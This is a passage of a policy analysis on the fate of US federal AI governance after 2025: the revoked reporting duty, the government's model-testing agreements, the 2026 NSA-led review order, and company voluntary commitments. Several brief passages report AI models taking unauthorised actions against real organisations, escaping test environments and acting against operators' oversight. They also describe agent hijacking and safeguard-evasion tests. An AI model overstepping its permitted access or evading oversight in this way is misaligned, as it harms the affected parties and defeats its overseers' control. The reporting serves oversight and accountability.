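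Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148 of 20 January 2025, which lists it at section 2(ggg). The Federal Register (2025) published the revoking order eight days later, and Trump confirmed its number in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Law firms have given different numbers for the revoking order, probably in part because of Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January. Its opening section describes it as revoking certain existing AI policies, although Trump had already revoked Biden's order three days earlier.

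Executive Order 14179 mainly affected work that agencies had done under the old order. Trump told his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to review all of that work with the agencies and identify anything that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Where they could not do this immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

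Little of the reporting duty was left to review. The survey was over and the rule was only a proposal, so the Commerce Department could end the duty by doing nothing. Neither of Trump's orders required the department to destroy the survey answers. The government may still hold them, but they would describe plans and safeguards from early 2024.

### The legal power that survived

Trump revoked Biden's instruction to use the Defense Production Act, but he could not repeal the act itself, and he left in place the 2012 order that delegates its information-gathering powers to the Commerce Department. The department could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new law. Nothing suggests that Trump objects to the act. He has used it to promote mining and energy production, including natural gas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act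 of 2026* (2026). In June 2026, he chose a voluntary scheme to get more access to frontier models, even though this compulsory power was available.

Most of the Defense Production Act of 1950 expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections that never expire, and the power to obtain information is not among them. So even if Trump had kept Biden's reporting duty, it would have lost its legal basis for several weeks that autumn.

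Since then Congress has renewed the act for months at a time. It extended the act first to 30 January 2026 and then, in the annual defense bill, to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the next stopgap funding law, would extend it to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If the final law kept that extension, which seems likely, the information power remains in force until 11 December.

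A House bill would extend the act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but there was no companion bill in the Senate in August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The vote suggests that the obstacle is finding time for the bill, not opposition to the act. Still, a government planning to rely on this power for several years would want the longer extension to pass first.

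Section 4.2 also told the commerce secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This part relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015. It also built on an order about checking the identity of foreign cloud customers, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. In his March 2025 letter, Trump noted that the national emergency was still in effect. He did not revoke his 2021 order, so he kept most of the legal basis for the cloud rule as well.

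### What became of the order's other products

Biden's order produced much more than the reporting duty, and some of the results outlasted it. The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements had a separate basis. Three of the order's other products had quite different outcomes.

The White House budget office had issued two memoranda in 2024, one on how federal agencies should use AI and the other on how they should buy it. Executive Order 14179 gave the office 60 days to revise them, and it issued replacements on 3 April 2025. The new memoranda kept much of the old system. Agencies still have chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI uses, and must test high-impact systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. The budget office merged two categories of risky AI into one and dropped the requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It also put more emphasis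 on speed and on buying American products.

The White House science office issued the framework for screening synthetic DNA in April 2024. Researchers with federal funding were to buy DNA only from suppliers that check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In May 2025, just after the main requirements were due to apply, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version, although the administration's AI Action Plan had called in July for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers with robust screening. Members of an industry consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, so some screening continued without a settled federal rule.

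The Homeland Security Department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Nvidia. It advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and produced voluntary guidelines in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, the department's acting secretary ended all memberships on its advisory committees, including those on this board. The board might have expired soon anyway, because the Homeland Security Act ends such committees after two years unless the secretary extends them.

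| Product | Text | Practice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for developers | Gone; no final rule before the revocation | One survey in 2024, with no later federal reports under it known | Partly back in 2026, through voluntary access focused on cyber capabilities |
| Budget office memoranda | New versions in April 2025 | Largely continues | Managing risky federal uses remains; reducing discrimination does not |
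| DNA screening framework | Under revision since May 2025 | Continues at suppliers that screen voluntarily | Largely intact |
| Homeland Security AI board | Gone | Ended on 20 January 2025 | No direct successor |

The memoranda and the board fared differently in large part because of Congress. The AI in Government Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, requires the budget office to issue guidance on federal AI use and update it every two years for a decade. A 2022 law requires the inventories. The new administration could rewrite the memoranda but could not lawfully leave agencies without guidance. The memoranda were also useful to the administration because it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, and they needed rules for doing so. The Homeland Security Act, by contrast, allows but does not require the secretary to create advisory committees such as the board.

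No law required Trump to keep the DNA framework, and he could have scrapped it. He probably ordered a revision instead because his administration was also worried about engineered pathogens and the framework placed few burdens on AI companies. But the new version was not finished on time despite this shared concern, which suggests that agreement on a danger may not be enough to preserve a safeguard against it.

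Of the four arrangements, the reporting duty had the strongest legal power behind it, with criminal penalties for companies that refused to answer. But the Defense Production Act does not oblige any president to ask AI developers for information. The companies had no reason to defend a duty that took up their time and gave officials sensitive details of their plans. The duty had also produced no public results that outsiders could cite in its defense. The main argument for keeping it was what it might reveal about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but hardly any of those existed yet.

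## What happened to the model testing agreements

The AI Safety Institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The order directed NIST to work on testing guidelines, but it did not require any company to sign an agreement. The Commerce Department ran the institute under its own authority, and both companies signed voluntarily. The agreements therefore did not depend on the order, and neither the department nor either company chose to end them.

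### The agreements of August 2024

According to Waters in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, the memoranda with the two companies gave the institute access to new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks and reducing those risks. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, expected the institute to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment".

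Public results followed within three months. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published a joint report in November 2024. They published another in December on OpenAI's o1. The testers checked whether the models could help with biological research, find and exploit software flaws, and do the work of software and AI engineers. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Because the reports include the tasks and scores, they remain the best public evidence of what the 2024 agreements produced.

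NIST announced the agreements but did not publish their texts, so outsiders do not know how much notice a company has to give before a release, whether it can hold back a particular model, or what the government may do with the test results.

### A new name and new tasks

The institute's prospects looked poor in early 2025. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and Axios expected a turn from AI safety to AI acceleration. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, he said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he added, although the institute's guidelines and agreements were all voluntary and it had no power to limit anyone.

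Lutnick's instructions changed the institute's work less than his language suggested. He told the center to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute had already been testing models for two of these risks. His main addition was to have the center look for hidden backdoors and covert political influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries, and compare those systems' abilities with those of American models.

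The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center more work, which suggests that the administration did not intend to close it. Under the plan, the center would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. It would also study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions, help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and support research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. Federal agencies, including the center, were to recruit leading AI researchers.

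The center kept testing American models that year. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the center's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI had reason to present the collaboration favourably, but its account is specific, and it shows that the testing was still working eight months after the change of president and well before the policy shift of 2026.

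The center also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that month. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the study. The center published a second evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

### The agreements of May 2026

Four days later, the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". According to NIST, officials had renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan.

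NIST also disclosed more about the testing than it had in 2024. Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that safeguards might hide. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that AISI set up in November 2024 and the new administration kept.

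The center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. This count is the best available measure of the practice, but it is rough, since a two-day check would count the same as a two-month investigation. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place under each president, how long they lasted, or whether any developer changed or delayed a model as a result.

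| | August 2024 to January 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Advancing the science of AI safety | Understanding national security risks, improving products voluntarily and following international competition |
| Risks tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, and weak safeguards | National security risks, mainly cyber, biological and chemical |
| Companies covered | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
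| Who sees results | The company, the institute and its British counterpart | The company, the center and experts from other agencies; NIST named no foreign partner in May |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned when NIST announced the agreements | Supported by the agreements |
| Publication | Joint reports on two American models | Evaluations of Chinese models, until officials stopped publication in June |

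The administration soon became less open about the new agreements. On 11 May, the Commerce Department's page about them showed an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to the center's website. The agreements seem to have continued, since Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

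### How Executive Order 14409 works

In June 2026, Trump added a second route to testing before release, under different officials. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up. The commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, was only one of the officials they had to consult, and the order does not name the center.

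The process has five steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber tasks. They also decide what level of ability counts as dangerous enough for review.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is above that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model above the level becomes a "covered frontier model".
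3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it wants to, because the order gives officials no power to require a licence.

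The 30 days end at the planned release to trusted partners, not to the public, so the government may see a model well over a month before ordinary users do. Anthropic had already tried a version of the fourth step with Project Glasswing, in which it gave its Claude Mythos model to a small group of companies first. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, those companies reportedly used the model to find thousands of flaws in common software, which developers could repair before attackers learned of them.

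Since the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be a covered frontier model. The center's agreements cover more than cyber abilities, so the order does not replace them. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the center to play a meaningful role in the new reviews because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

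Ropes & Gray, another law firm, points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, now decides which commercial models deserve attention, using criteria on which the public cannot comment. Developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. Secrecy makes the threshold harder to game and avoids publishing a detailed list of dangerous cyber tasks, which could help attackers. But it also allows officials to raise or lower the threshold without anyone outside noticing, which makes it hard to tell whether the scheme still serves its original purpose.

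### The postponed signing and the unpublished framework

Trump shelved the May draft because he was concerned about stifling innovation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change in the June version was to shorten the review window from 90 days to 30. That is a large concession to developers, because a company could lose its lead over competitors during a three-month wait, while one month is closer to the time it might spend on final testing anyway.

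The order reversed the administration's direction, though the administration did not admit this. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* praises Trump for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and contrasts Biden's "top-down" approach with Trump's cooperation with industry. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* instead treats the order as the latest shift by an administration struggling to settle on a clear policy.

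Changes among Trump's advisers probably contributed. David Sacks, who had led Trump's AI policy, left that role earlier in the year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to his concerns. Sacks publicly objected to the new direction, warning in late June that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's own strategy of the year before, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). A change of advisers can therefore affect this kind of arrangement almost as much as an election can.

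Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but refused to publish it, although the order requires secrecy for the benchmark and not for the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast ..." an official told Axios. Its article *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Sources told Semafor, however, that these companies had not seen the framework's details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the earlier draft was only an outline.

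Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with that meeting. According to their accounts, relayed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, though officials had not clearly defined those abilities or risks. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible, to be held in high-security environments with detailed access logs. The developer's own employees may have only limited access during the review. If so, taking part would slow research at a company that uses its newest model for that work, giving it a reason to submit the model late or for only a few days.

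People who disagree about most other AI policy criticised the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is far more sceptical of regulation, described a "de facto licensing regime" and feared something more arbitrary than Biden's approach. The secrecy also prevents foreign governments from judging what the framework would require a company to reveal, or whether Washington could share any of it.

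### Changes at the center

The center has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days in April 2026 before officials reportedly pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, also mentions staff departures.

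The same report puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Congress set aside up to $10 million for AISI in 2024. Funding has hardly changed, although the center now has more tasks and has agreements with five companies instead of two. Agencies that lend it experts may cover some of the added work.

Trump also renamed the center a second time. In late September he signed an order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name is almost no evidence of a change in policy, because for now the order applies the new term to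 the same technologies as the old one.

The halt in publication is more serious. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in *CAISI Letter* (2026). He agreed with giving the NSA a role but asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, partly because its reports had warned American businesses about flaws in DeepSeek's models. The 60-day deadline passed in August, but in November the Associated Press described publication as still stopped.

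Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political staff could alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Without published reports, outsiders have little chance of finding out which view is right.

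### How much of the arrangement survived

The parties replaced the text of the 2024 memoranda but kept the government's access to models before and after release. Neither version is public, so outsiders cannot check whether the new terms give the government more or less freedom than the old ones.

The center has continued testing models and now tests them from more companies. Officials also reviewed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI before its release in July 2026. By November 2026 the center had stopped publishing evaluations, but it still publishes guidance. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act out of control during training or testing.

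How far the purpose survived depends on the risk. Biological weapons and cyberattacks have been on the list throughout. AI that evades human control, a third danger in Biden's order, was missing from the examples in Lutnick's 2025 statement but has partly come back, in different terms, in the October guidance. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine their operator's limits or human oversight, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that NIST presented the guidance as progress on one of the tasks in the administration's Action Plan.

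The institute's public reporting has declined the most. In 2024 it tested American models and published the results. Under Trump, the center published evaluations of mostly Chinese models, then stopped publishing those too. The arrangement is probably more useful than it was in 2024 to an official who wants to know what a new model can do, but it is much less useful to a foreign government or an independent researcher, who would have to take the results on trust.

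### Why the testing continued

The simplest explanation is that the agreements serve the companies' interests. The companies get free testing by people with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which private firms can't easily buy, and OpenAI fixed two serious flaws as a result. They can also tell customers that the government has examined their models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that it finds the testing useful or prefers it to the alternative.

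But this interest does not explain the timing of the newer agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI could have used free testing in 2024 too, but they signed only in May 2026. According to Axios, the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering clearance of new models before release. The companies may have found a voluntary agreement attractive as a way to avoid a compulsory one, which Congress is now considering anyway.

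Developers also depend on the government's goodwill for export permissions and federal contracts. In June 2026, officials placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This effectively took both models off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Forlini. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban on foreigners using Fable 5 "chaotic". The following month, OpenAI and Google both showed the government new models in advance. They already had agreements to do so and might have done it without the June controls, but the controls gave all developers a reason not to ignore officials.

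Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is a useful test of this explanation. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Yet in May its testing agreement was still in force, with updated terms.

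A testing agreement can survive open hostility between a company and part of the government, but goodwill may still matter. A company under attack from one department has more reason than usual to stay on good terms with another, and ending the agreement would have supported the claim that Anthropic was a security risk. Neither side has published the dates of testing, so it is unclear whether the center tested any Anthropic models during the worst weeks of the dispute.

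The growing cyber abilities of new models explain much of what happened in 2026, including the expansion of testing and the NSA's leading role in the new scheme. Mythos alarmed Bessent and helped to reopen contact between the White House and Anthropic, according to Axios. The June order's narrow focus also supports this explanation. However, testing had already continued through 2025, before these models existed, so their abilities are a poor explanation for the agreements' survival in the first year after the election.

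Britain's AI Safety Institute, which works with many of the same companies, also survived a change of government. A Conservative government founded it in November 2023, and it continued after Labour took power in July 2024. In February 2025, four months before Lutnick made a similar change in Washington, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security and not to work on bias or free speech. In July 2026 it was still testing American models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Nolan, the institute disclosed that the two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

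The British case supports the explanation based on company interest. American developers kept handing over models before release, although they depend far less on London than on Washington and no British law requires it. The case also suggests that dropping the word "safety" is weak evidence that a government has lost interest in testing, and that a government can focus on security without keeping results secret. But it is a fairly mild test of political durability, because Labour had never campaigned against the institute and had promised stricter rules for the most powerful models. The American agreements faced a harder test, since the incoming president had promised to repeal his predecessor's AI policy.

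## Whether companies kept the voluntary commitments

A government office with its own staff was party to the testing agreements, but nobody was assigned to check the pledges that companies made at the White House in 2023, so keeping them was largely up to the companies. The most thorough audit found that the average company could document only about half of what it had promised. The audit's evidence ends three weeks before Trump took office, and later evidence is less complete.

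### The eight commitments and who made them

Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. All made essentially the same eight pledges, although some develop few models of their own.

The scope changed slightly between the first two rounds. The July pledges about particular models applied only to models beyond the industry frontier, so a company just behind the leaders could have kept releasing new models without being covered. The September version covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

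Nobody formally withdrew the voluntary commitments when the presidency changed. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order but not promises the companies had made themselves. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation arrived, but they did not say whose regulation would count, so a company could argue that the EU AI Act has already released it.

The last column of this table gives the average score for each commitment in the audit by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

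| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Information sharing | Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased weights from theft, including by employees | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
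| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, privacy, bias and the protection of children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate workers and the public | 35% |

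### What the audit found

Wang and her co-authors divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text, and applied them to 16 companies, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a point only if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched these documents by hand, used an AI search tool to find more, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

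Many of the disagreements came from the pledges' vague wording. Companies had promised to protect children, for example, without saying what that would involve. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

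The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that made their pledges in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that did so in September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's business better. If so, a high score may reflect what a company would have done without the pledge.

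Watermarking scores are inflated because many companies made no image or audio models and passed with nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on model-weight security. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but its results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the 11 companies at zero but the table of scores gives full marks, raising the average to 23%. The overall average is about 53% either way.

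For a foreign government, the most important indicator is whether companies shared information with the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, both because of their testing agreements with AISI, so the score was 12.5%. The researchers counted only non-public information and gave no credit for selling AI to agencies, testifying to Congress or answering investigators. They also rejected Meta's claim that it had met its information-sharing pledge by publishing material about its models.

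More companies met the other parts of the information-sharing pledge. All 16 belonged to a consortium run by AISI, which counted as a forum for developing shared standards. Only seven belonged to a forum that clearly shared information about risks, usually the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Nine shared non-public information with other companies. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft would probably now meet the pledge to share information with government because of the agreements they signed in May 2026. That would double the government-sharing score to 25%, but the 2023 pledge did not require those agreements.

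### What the scores can and cannot measure

The audit counted a commitment as unmet if there was no public evidence that the company had kept it. Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven privately and scored badly. A company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, since the description could help a thief. It may also need permission to disclose what it has told the government, so the scores for both weight security and government sharing are better read as minimums. But a reward for reporting flaws only works if outsiders know about it, so the eight companies with no public evidence of one probably had none.

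An earlier check had the opposite problem, because it relied on companies' descriptions of their own conduct, which could easily flatter them. In July 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Their answers showed progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing and public reporting. Wang's team required documents and still reached broadly similar conclusions.

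The audit stops at 31 December 2024, when Biden was still president, so it cannot show whether companies dropped their pledges after Trump took office. Compliance was already incomplete in the audit period, under the president who had asked for the pledges, so gaps that observers found in 2025 may predate the new administration.

### What changed after January 2025

The clearest change after the election was at Anthropic. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the company had removed the 2023 commitments from its website, and TechCrunch reported the removal in early March 2025. Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The removal seems to have been temporary. Wang's paper, published later that year, praises an Anthropic page that lists every commitment alongside the company's actions, and recommends that other developers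 do the same.

Most of the other disputes concerned a different set of pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, among them xAI, which had not joined the White House pledges. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to share details that were too sensitive to publish with trusted parties, including their home governments. For most of the leading companies, that is the US government, so other countries would still depend on American officials to pass the information on.

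Several companies were late with safety documents in 2025:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests, and published one about three weeks later. It had called the release experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, but Google said it was keeping its commitments.
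- xAI published a draft safety framework in February and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. It also released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and added one the following month.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

Competition explains the delays at least as well as the new administration's dislike of safety rules does. Under any president, a company that holds back a model until its safety report is ready loses ground to competitors. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, while Biden was still in office, and did not publish the safety report until August.

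Some companies gave competition as a reason for loosening their policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. It said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. Under the third version, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over competitors, it no longer promises to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The policy had served as Anthropic's framework under the Seoul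 commitments, which are hard to reconcile with a decision to continue development because competitors are doing so.

Anthropic also cited politics in its explanation, saying that government action on safety had been slow and that policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. A promise to pause is easier to keep if a company expects the government to hold its rivals to the same standard soon, and Anthropic had less reason to expect this under an administration that opposed such rules. The election may therefore have made competitive pressure harder to resist, even where competition was the immediate reason for a change. Still, most of the documented retreats followed competitive pressure, and the one that most clearly followed the election was a change to a web page that Anthropic partly reversed.

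### Later audits

Two regular scorecards cover the period after the inauguration, though neither measures compliance with the White House text. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, probably in part because the index added new indicators and new companies, including xAI, which scored 14.

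The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+, and Google DeepMind from D+ to C. The institute also changed its indicators, but it is unlikely to favor the industry. The leading companies may have improved their safety work somewhat while the industry as a whole disclosed less. Neither scorecard can separate the effect of the election from that of other events that year.

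### The 2026 Accord compared with the 2023 text

By September 2026, the White House was again asking companies for pledges. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is narrower than the 2023 commitments but goes further on checking compliance.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
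| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication, bias and other social harms | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models gaining unintended access to computer systems |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts take part in red-teaming | An external auditor or evaluator checks whether controls work |
| Board committee | None | An independent committee receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems |
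| Reports to government | Work toward sharing information on risks | None among the four layers of control |
| Reports to the public | Capabilities, limitations and safety tests of significant new models | None among the four layers of control |
| Deadlines | None | None in the text; first dates set in December 2026 |
| Penalties | None | None |

All of the Accord's six signatories except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies that made those commitments did not sign the Accord. Amazon's founder and Palantir's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. The Accord does not replace the 2023 commitments, so this does not mean that Amazon and Palantir have abandoned them.

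The Accord's main improvements on the 2023 text are the auditor and the board committee. The 2023 text already asked companies to use independent experts in red-teaming and to publish their safety evaluations, but it did not provide for an independent audit of their controls. Under the Accord, an outside auditor has to review the controls, and directors have to be told the result. But Business Standard points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass quite different tests.

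Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to this kind of gap when she asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. California has begun to address it with new laws signed in October that, according to Crowell & Moring, create a process for validating AI auditors, which the Accord lacks.

Wang and her co-authors had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies making them and allow the public to verify compliance. The Accord suits its signatories better than its predecessor did, since most of them develop frontier models. It is still vague about what counts as an adequate control, and the public may learn even less than before. A company could satisfy all four layers without publishing anything or telling federal officials what its auditor found. The government may still learn about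 dangerous capabilities through CAISI's separate access to models.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could make the Accord more precise over time, but Crowell & Moring warns of antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to say little at the meetings or to avoid agreeing to anything that would delay a release.

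Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments, and Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These incidents probably explain the Accord's clause on unintended access. They also gave the companies a practical reason to sign, since customers and insurers may want the same assurances.

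### The first deadlines

On 3 December 2026, officials met the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and the White House announced the first dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to do the following:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place;
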